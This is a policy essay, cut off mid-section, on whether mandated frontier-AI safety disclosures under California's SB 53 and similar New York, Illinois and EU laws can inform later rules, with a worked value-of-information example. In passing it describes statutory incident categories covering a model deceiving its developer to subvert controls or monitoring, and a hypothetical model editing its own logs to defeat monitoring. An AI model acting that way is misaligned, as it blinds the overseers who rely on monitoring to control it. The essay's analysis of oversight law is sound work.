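# Mandated AI disclosures as an evidence base for later rulemaking and legislation

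## Why some governments ask for information before they set rules

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It sets few standards for how safe a model has to be. Its supporters defend that choice partly by arguing that nobody in government yet knows enough to write such standards well, and that the companies' reports will help later lawmakers do so. It is not yet clear whether this will work. The first official reports under the law are due on January 1, 2027.

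### Basic terms

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model of the kind that runs chatbots and coding agents. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, defines it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

SB 53 separates frontier models from others by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for whichever models are currently the most capable. A model can fit one definition but not the other, which is one reason the law requires a yearly review of its definition. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning frontier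 developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

A substantive rule tells a company what it must or must not do, beyond reporting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates this with food regulation. A ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is what the paper calls process regulation. A disclosure-first statute consists mostly of process regulation. SB 53 is close to a pure disclosure law, but it also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, whose content they largely choose themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, told reporters that it set transparency requirements "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates", according to The Hill.

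In rulemaking, an agency writes binding regulations under powers that an elected legislature has given it through legislation. SB 53 grants very little rulemaking power. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, may adopt regulations that let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. The state's Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the Legislature but cannot adopt them. If the reports show that California needs a new safety standard, legislators would have to pass another bill, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to issue the standard.

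### The evidence dilemma

Developers know far more about their models than lawmakers do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, lists training data, safety problems found during development and internal test results among the information that stays inside the companies. Outsiders cannot easily get this information themselves. Independent researchers cannot afford to replicate a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and the companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public.

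Unreleased models raise a harder problem, because a regulator may not know that they exist. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator can compel documents only from a company that the law covers, but it needs those documents to learn the facts that determine coverage, such as training compute and how staff use the model.

Lawmakers have limited information about AI, but waiting for more carries its own risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If lawmakers act too early, their rules may target the wrong thing. For instance, several governments tied their requirements to training compute, and developers then found ways to make models more capable by using more compute when the model answers a question, which the thresholds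 do not count. But lawmakers who wait too long may fail to prevent the harm that prompted the rule. Bengio and colleagues call this trade-off the evidence dilemma.

Tobacco is the usual cautionary example of waiting to act, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Cigarette companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation came in 1966 and required a one-line warning on the packet. The report concludes that governments should require companies to share what they know, but says it does not mean to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

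The US Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, two years before the warning line. Lawmakers knew this and still wrote a weak rule because the companies lobbied for one. Hiding research surely made the lobbying easier, but missing information was only part of the problem.

Company reports can also supply only some of the information lawmakers lack, because nobody has the rest. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave afterwards. A reporting duty passes a company's existing knowledge to the state, and it creates new knowledge only when it makes the company carry out or write down an assessment that it would otherwise have skipped. This effect may be considerable. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice warning businesses not to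 put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer might later find the document. Without a duty to document these dangers, companies may have no record of them to disclose.

Casper and colleagues argue that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, which might ban the wrong thing at great cost. But they see it as a reason to pass a reporting rule now, because the worst likely result is that some companies fill in unnecessary paperwork. They note that industry called for more research to delay regulation in the fights over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, and they suspect that some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy serve the same purpose.

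Developers worry that their reports will be used as evidence for later rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this happens but argue that, when it does, the information will have persuaded the people's representatives to act, and a democracy should not protect itself from its own access to information. That seems right in principle, but a company that expects its report to be used against it still has a motive to write an uninformative one.

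Starting with disclosure also has support among people who do not want strict regulation. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to set rules before asking for information. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would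 also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the models' development.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security if smaller models proved just as dangerous. He wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, yet he conceded that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He thus acknowledged both sides of the evidence dilemma without saying how to resolve it. Senator Scott Wiener complained of being told "that the risks are urgent but we must move with caution" and rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

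After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on the question. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17, 2025. The report does not endorse any bill. Its central recommendation is to require public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harms after a model's release, which would give the state better grounds for later decisions. Bommasani and colleagues call this evidence-generating policy and sum it up as "trust but verify". They mean that the state should rely on developers' expertise, since developers understand the technology best, but verify their claims through outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers.

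The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index showed how much information was missing. The index scores companies on how much they reveal, and major developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for the steps they take to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

The working group's report also contains a small example of the mechanism it recommends. To show that the risks had grown since the veto, it relies heavily on documents that companies had published voluntarily. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were necessary. When Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025, his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, quoted the report's passage on this evidence,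 and the Legislature cited the report in the findings that open the statute. Information from company documents therefore made its way into a law before any duty to report existed. This suggests that lawmakers will use such material, though it somewhat weakens the case that they need a mandate to get it. The Legislature's answer was that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail.

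Before the July amendments, SB 53 covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The amendments added published safety protocols and incident reports. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that legislators removed part of the "verify" half, a requirement for third-party audits of some systems, before the final vote. Legislators also set a much higher threshold for which incidents a company must report than earlier drafts had.

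Industry lobbying is a less flattering explanation for the final form of California's law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied, and that safety and liability provisions were negotiated away. The two explanations are compatible, since a legislator might sincerely think that evidence should come first and also know that the governor had vetoed the last bill that went further. But if California held back because it lacked evidence, good reports should make substantive rules more likely. If industry opposition was the obstacle, even excellent reports might not lead to any.

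### What the disclosures are for

The clearest statement of the law's purpose came a year after it passed. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) restate the evidence dilemma and write that SB 53 aims to ease it by "generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies". They call the law a "critical first step that will inform the policies that follow" and think it should not be the last. Their account is a sympathetic one, since Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report, and Cuéllar contributed to both.

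The Legislature was vaguer. In one finding, it declares a need for a law that keeps up with frontier research and will "alert policymakers and the public" when the most advanced systems pose serious dangers. In another, it concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislators did not write in any of the sixteen findings in AGORA's text that the reports are meant to supply the basis for that legislation. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) came closer when it listed "responsiveness" among the law's virtues in its signing announcement, but it was referring to the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations for updating the law, which draw on stakeholders, technological developments and international standards. One can thus fairly read SB 53 as meant to inform later policy, and the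 people whose ideas shaped the law certainly intended that, but this is not its only purpose and perhaps not its main one.

A disclosure law can do several other jobs:

- It can inform the public. The findings mention public trust several times, and customers or journalists may act on what they read without any new law.
- It can shame companies. A developer whose published framework looks flimsy beside a rival's may improve it to avoid the comparison.
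- It can turn promises into obligations. Wiener described the bill as codifying safety commitments that leading developers had already made voluntarily. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it.
- It can help the state respond to an emergency, which is why a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident and only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

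These jobs call for different information. An emergency office needs one report about one event, quickly. Someone drafting a safety standard can wait months but needs many reports in a comparable form, including reports of failures that hurt nobody. A confidential document can't inform the public or shame a developer, but it can still be very useful to a legislator who is allowed to see it. SB 53 could therefore succeed at several of these jobs and contribute nothing to later rules. Bommasani and colleagues similarly divide the government's own uses of transparency into buying AI products, enforcing existing rules, and designing policy. In designing policy, knowing what developers do about safety helps to show "if further policy interventions are required to lower risk to acceptable levels".

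### Five conditions for better rules

For a company's report to improve a later rule, five things have to go right.

1. The duty to report covers the facts that matter for the rule. The share of relevant events or facts that it covers is its capture rate. SB 53's high bar for incidents suggests a low one, since a near miss that harmed no one will often fall outside it.
2. The reports are accurate and detailed. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about those models to disclose. A careful account and a reassuring paragraph might both comply.
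3. The reports reach the people who write rules. In California these are mainly legislators, and the companies' reports go to an emergency agency.
4. Those people use them. Reading is not enough: the content has to change what someone proposes, how they vote or what they decide to leave alone.
5. The resulting rule is better than it would have been without the reports.

All five conditions must hold, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about one third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues surveyed the new reporting frameworks in several jurisdictions and judged their usefulness in practice uncertain because the frameworks were so recent.

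One can check the first four conditions against the record, at least in principle, by reading the statute, comparing reports with what later came out, following a document from office to office and looking for it in committee analyses. The fifth is harder to check because it depends on what the rule would have been without the reports. A new law's citation of a company report would not establish that the report changed the law, and neither would the fact that the law came after the reports. SB 53, for example, drew on the companies' voluntary disclosures, but it might have come out the same without them.

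Better evidence that the reports helped would be a provision that changed between drafts because of a reported fact that the drafters could not have got from the press, outside researchers or the companies' voluntary publications. One rough check is whether a state with no reporting law adopts the same rule just as early. If it does, the reports probably added little. There should also be signs that the changed provision worked, for example that it covered the models that later caused trouble, or that companies' costs were close to what the drafters had predicted. A decision not to regulate also counts if the reports showed that a feared problem was rare and later events confirmed this.

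Waiting for more information may lead to a better rule, but harm occurs in the meantime. Nothing in SB 53 stops California from passing a substantive rule tomorrow, so the law causes delay only if legislators treat the coming reports as a reason to wait. In that case, a somewhat better rule in 2029 could easily do less good than a mediocre one in 2027.

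## How a company's report can reach lawmakers under current AI statutes

SB 53's first annual reports are not out yet, but its text is already relevant to the first three conditions because it specifies what developers must report, who receives the reports and who may read them. Developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, where lawmakers can read them. They report critical safety incidents to the state in confidence, and large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Employees can also report their employer. Lawmakers see an incident report or an employee's report only if an official decides to pass it on, and no clause in SB 53 lets anyone pass on an internal-use summary.

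Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of the statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous medical advice therefore has nothing to report under these duties, and the reports will give lawmakers little evidence about such everyday harms.

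### Published frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a company that loosens a threshold must publicly explain why.

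SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a September 11 hearing, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Two companies can define their thresholds so differently that a legislator cannot tell which is more cautious.

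A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Each report must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in its system card, a document that leading developers already publish with their models. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use.

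An earlier version of the bill would have required disclosures that the final law does not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes a duty to state how much access outside evaluators had before release and what limits the company placed on what they could tell the public or the government. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the company would also have had to explain why it was going ahead. This information would be useful to anyone drafting a rule on outside testing.

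Under SB 53, developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law gives no agency an express right to read the full text. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit over a violation, but that would help with enforcing SB 53 more than with drafting new legislation.

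Publication is still the widest route to lawmakers, since nobody has to approve it. But SB 53 makes no official responsible for collecting the published documents, comparing them or telling legislators what is in them, so legislative staff would have to do that themselves or rely on researchers and advocates.

### Critical safety incidents

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
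2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception category can cover an event that harms nobody. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft.

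The July version counted any unauthorized access to the weights, any loss of control that damaged only property, and deception whether or not it demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the later narrowing of the definition among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. The change is defensible because an emergency office that receives hundreds of minor reports may overlook the serious one. But it also lowers the capture rate, because the narrower definition leaves out most near misses.

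Under SB 53, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee's analysts read the bill as still requiring the report to the Office in that case. Only large developers face a civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to report.

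Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the section of the code that sets out the reporting form. It has four required items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include the cause, the safeguard that failed or what the developer has changed since. A developer can put these in its statement, and the office may be able to add questions, but a statement of a few sentences could comply.

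The 15-day reporting deadline makes this worse. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that a company may not know all the facts by then, and asked for more flexibility. Their concern is reasonable, but it could equally justify requiring a second, fuller report after the company has investigated. SB 53 permits an amended report but does not require one, so the state may never receive the explanation that would be most useful for writing a rule.

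Developers and members of the public can submit reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident information is sorted is one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Their co-author Michael Chen has since moved to the office, so at least one person there has studied the problem closely.

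Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a public records request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may, but need not, send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. SB 53 gives legislators no right to demand a report, and they may not know one exists until the annual summary comes out.

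Some of these reports could also go to the federal government instead of California, because the office can accept a federal standard as equivalent even if it requires no report to the state. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (September 2026) finds similar provisions in New York and Illinois and notes that Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI framework. Unlike California and Illinois, New York requires developers who follow the federal standard to send copies of their reports to the state at the same time.

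### Internal-use summaries and employee reports

Large frontier developers send their internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The law leaves the content of these summaries largely open. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them particularly important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment" and transparency reports cover only released models.

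Lawmakers have the least access to these summaries. The summaries are exempt from the Public Records Act, and the office must restrict them to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". The clause that lets officials send material to the Legislature names only incident reports and employee reports, so the natural reading is that the office may not forward the summaries. A senator drafting a bill on internal use arguably has a need to know, but "personnel" would not ordinarily describe a senator. The annual report covers only critical safety incidents, so it does not give lawmakers this information either.

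The July version would have required companies to publish these assessments, but within two months the text had changed to make this information nearly unreachable. Secrecy has a real justification, because a description of how a model might evade its developer's controls could help an attacker. The trade groups also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might break into the state's files. But the Legislature's finding in defense of confidentiality concerns the danger of disclosure to the public, and it does not explain why a legislative committee could not read a summary in private. The governor may have better access, since the office is part of the governor's administration and its staff can presumably brief superiors who need to know. Outsiders would have trouble tracing any influence the summaries had through such briefings.

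Employees can report information that their company prefers not to disclose. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's disclosure rules. They can report a danger before any incident has happened, so their reports can include warnings that the incident form would miss.

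Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors each quarter. These internal reports do not go to the state. Employee reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general may forward them to the Legislature under the same conditions as incident reports. California's older whistleblower law provides another route by protecting employees who testify to a public body's inquiry about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

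The September amendments removed contractors from the protected group. The committee's analysts pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find dangerous behavior) therefore lack this protection, although they may be the only outsiders who have seen the evidence.

### The annual reports

SB 53 asks three state bodies for yearly reports, starting on January 1, 2027:

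- The Office of Emergency Services reports anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, to the Legislature and the governor.
- The attorney general does the same for employee reports.
- The Department of Technology recommends to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

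The Department of Technology must act "on or before" January 1, while the other two must produce reports "beginning" on that date, which might let them deliver later in 2027.

Anonymizing and aggregating reports works well when thousands of hospitals or factories file them, but with only a handful of AI developers, it can remove most of what a lawmaker would want to know. Suppose five companies file reports and the office counts three incidents in a year, all involving deception by a model. That total doesn't show whether one company had all three, which would point to enforcement against that company, or three companies had one each, which would suggest a weakness across the industry and perhaps the need for a new rule.

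More detail would distinguish these cases but could also identify the company. If the report described a March incident during internal testing of a coding agent, competitors and journalists could probably guess which company was involved. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general has to protect the employee too, and on a safety team of ten, almost any detail might expose the one who complained. Small numbers also make trends unreliable, because a rise from one incident to three could reflect more dangerous models, better detection, or a new company crossing the revenue threshold.

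The loss can be avoided. An official could write that a monitoring system failed because the model could edit its own logs, without saying whose model it was, and a legislator could base a rule on that finding. The office could also send the full reports to a committee in confidence, in addition to publishing the totals. SB 53 permits both approaches but does not require either, so what lawmakers learn will depend largely on how the people writing the first reports understand their job.

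The Department of Technology must "assess recent evidence and developments", but no clause entitles it to see confidential filings. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send it incident and employee reports if they consider it an appropriate state agency. It probably cannot receive internal-use summaries unless its staff count as personnel with a need to know. It can consult companies and academics, but they decide how much to tell it. It does not automatically receive the other two annual reports either, and in the first year they are due at the same time as its own, so it may finish its advice before it can read them.

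The Department of Technology's assignment under SB 53 is also narrow. It reviews which companies the law covers but need not review what they must report. If the first year shows that the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out important events, the department has no duty to say so. Neither does the Office of Emergency Services, whose report need not include recommendations.

### Two powers that the final bill removed

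In the July version, the attorney general could redefine "large developer" by regulation, with the first update due by January 1, 2027 and another each year after that. But an attorney general who found that poorly funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law before covering them. The September amendments replaced the regulations with recommendations from the Department of Technology. They also dropped the duty to alert the Legislature about smaller developers, although such developers may one day be dangerous, according to the statute's findings.

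There is a decent case for the change. The attorney general brings the lawsuits under SB 53, and a prosecutor who could also decide which companies the law covers would hold a lot of power. Companies can plan more easily around a threshold that only the Legislature can change. Legislators can also make larger changes than the attorney general could, such as replacing training compute with a different measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Department of Technology may recommend criteria based on what a model can do.

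This process is slow. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a California bill usually takes effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators agree that it is urgent or the state finds another vehicle, such as the budget. A recommendation made in January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, and only if a legislator introduces a bill, both chambers pass it and the governor signs it. The delay matters because, as the committee's analysts observed, developers may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophe as training becomes more efficient. Still, legislators can move fast when they want to. SB 53 went from its July rewrite to the governor's signature in under three months.

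The September amendments also dropped the requirement for independent audits. Under the July committee's amendments, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The committee chose a late start date to give a young auditing industry time to grow. An opponent could object that the state should not impose a duty before competent auditors and agreed standards exist, and that an audit against a company's own protocol does little to show whether the protocol is any good. The second objection seems stronger to me, because a fixed date would have given auditors a reason to set up in business.

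No auditor checks the reports, so their accuracy depends mainly on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and someone has to discover a falsehood before the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The trade groups still considered $1 million excessive for a paperwork error.

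California has since moved partway back toward audits. Moses describes two newer laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to join a registry from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight in November 2026.

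### New York, Illinois and the European Union

John Bailey, in a comparison for AEI, treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as variations on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, suspects that the states coordinated them. Much of the wording is identical, including the four categories of critical safety incident. The laws differ more in what officials can do with a report.

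| Jurisdiction | Who receives confidential reports | Who recommends changes to the law | What officials can change without a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general for employee reports | Department of Technology, on three definitions, from 2027 | Which federal incident-reporting standards count as equivalent |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same office, on any part of the law, from 2028 | Reporting and publication requirements; equivalent federal standards |
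| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | The same agency, consulting the attorney general, on any part of the law, from 2029 | Filing forms; equivalent federal standards |
| European Union | European Commission, through its AI Office | European Commission | The compute threshold, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

New York has the strongest link between company reports and lawmakers of the three states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident after forming a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The new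 office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other "governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include legislators. It can therefore share the kind of document that California's office apparently has to keep to itself.

The New York office can also write regulations that add reporting or publication requirements, and the act lists information from after an incident as an example. If the first reports omitted causes, the office could require a follow-up report without waiting for the legislature. The office may adopt rules to implement the act, but the act contains no safety standard for models, so a regulation that set one would probably invite a legal challenge.

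New York might also share its reports with other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. New York's amended act is weaker than California's law in that it has no provisions on employee reports.

Illinois relies on auditors instead of regulations. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a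 redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

These audits should make the companies' reports more accurate, but state officials get only the redacted version, even when they ask the company for access. The auditor also checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote, so a lawmaker could learn from the audits that companies follow their frameworks without learning whether those frameworks are adequate.

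Illinois improved on California's division of labor by having the agency that reads the incident reports also recommend changes to the law. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have had a separate technology department review the definitions. Under the enacted law, the agency may recommend changes to any part of the act, but it has no general power to make them. The act's list of reports that officials may send to lawmakers covers only incident reports, so internal-use summaries face much the same obstacle as in California.

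The European Union has the closest equivalent to the power that California removed. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 51 lets the European Commission amend that figure by delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under authority from the EU's legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law without new legislation.

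The Commission can also apply the duties to a model that falls below the compute threshold. California's working group, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that EU officials may consider other measures, such as a model's capabilities or number of users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and receives their reports of serious incidents, so the people who see the evidence work for the body that can change the threshold. But a new threshold changes only which developers have the duties. To change the duties themselves, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the AI Act to Parliament and the Council, much as a California official would have to persuade the Legislature to pass another bill.

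## What theory predicts about waiting for reports and about what firms disclose

Even if a report can legally reach a lawmaker, it improves a later rule only if it could change what the lawmaker does. A legislature that is certain to pass or certain to reject a bill, whatever the reports contain, gains nothing from them for that decision. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from better-informed choices the value of information. A small example with made-up numbers shows how far this value can fall when reports cover only some of the relevant facts.

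### When waiting for reports pays

Suppose a safety rule would cost society 20 units, and the legislature does not know whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. In a high-risk world, the rule would prevent a loss of 100. In a low-risk world, there is no loss to prevent, so the rule would waste 20. With no further information, the rule is worth passing if the probability of high risk is above 0.2, because the expected loss without the rule is then greater than 20.

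If the probability of a high-risk world is 0.15, having no rule costs 15 on average, which is less than the rule's cost of 20. Perfect reports would always reveal a high-risk world, so the legislature would adopt the rule only when needed, at an average cost of 3, and the reports would be worth 12. But if the capture rate is 0.2, reports reveal a high-risk world only one time in five. The average cost is then 0.15 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 100) = 12.6, so the reports are worth only 2.4, before subtracting the cost of writing and reading them.

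| Probability of high risk | Pass the rule now | Never pass it | Wait for perfect reports | Wait, with a capture rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20 | 15 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 25.2 |

At a probability of 0.3, waiting is much better than acting now if the reports are perfect, but worse if their capture rate is 0.2. The two options break even where 0.3 × (100 − 80c) = 20, with c as the capture rate, so waiting is better only if c is above about 0.42.

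The figure of 25.2 assumes that the legislature does nothing if no alarming report arrives. That would be a mistake with a capture rate of 0.2, because the absence of an alarming report lowers the probability of high risk only from 0.3 to about 0.26, and the legislature should still pass the rule. Above a capture rate of 0.42, silence brings the probability below 0.2 and the legislature can reasonably hold off. Legislators should therefore be only slightly reassured if California's first annual report lists no critical safety incidents, because the definition leaves out most near misses. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger as a case of misplaced reassurance. Its nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986 helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

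The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose the reports wrongly indicate high risk 10% of the time when risk is low. If the probability of high risk is 0.15, unnecessary rules would then cost 1.7 on average, offsetting most of the 2.4 that reporting had saved.

It also assumes that no harm occurs before the report arrives. At a probability of 0.3, even perfect reports are not worth waiting for if more than about 47% of the loss occurs before the rule takes effect. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more strongly that when risks spread swiftly and exponentially, delay can be "orders of magnitude costlier than early intervention". Whether a given AI risk spreads that way is often disputed.

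The option to repeal the rule later would favor acting first. If the legislature could pass the rule now and repeal it once reports showed that the risk was low, acting now would cost less than 20 on average. But this would require reports that can show low risk, and incident reports mostly provide evidence of danger.

Finally, the legislature may ignore what it learns. If it acts on only half of the alarming reports, a capture rate of 0.2 works like one of 0.1, and the saving at a probability of 0.15 falls from 2.4 to 1.2. At a probability of 0.3, the capture rate multiplied by the chance that the legislature responds has to exceed 0.42. If reports catch 60% of high-risk worlds and the legislature acts on 60% of those reports, the product is 0.36, which is too low. A clause that keeps internal-use summaries away from legislators therefore reduces the value of reporting just as a narrow duty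 to report does.

Officials have options between acting and waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm whose interests differ from society's. Everyone in the model learns about a technology partly by scaling it up and partly by letting time pass. They show that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the firm may scale up and changes as information arrives. Such a limit would make reports more valuable, because an official could use each one to adjust the cap. But SB 53 gives no agency the power to set a cap.

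### The ratchet effect

The example treats the capture rate as fixed, but companies partly choose it. They write the reports, and they know that lawmakers may base rules on them.

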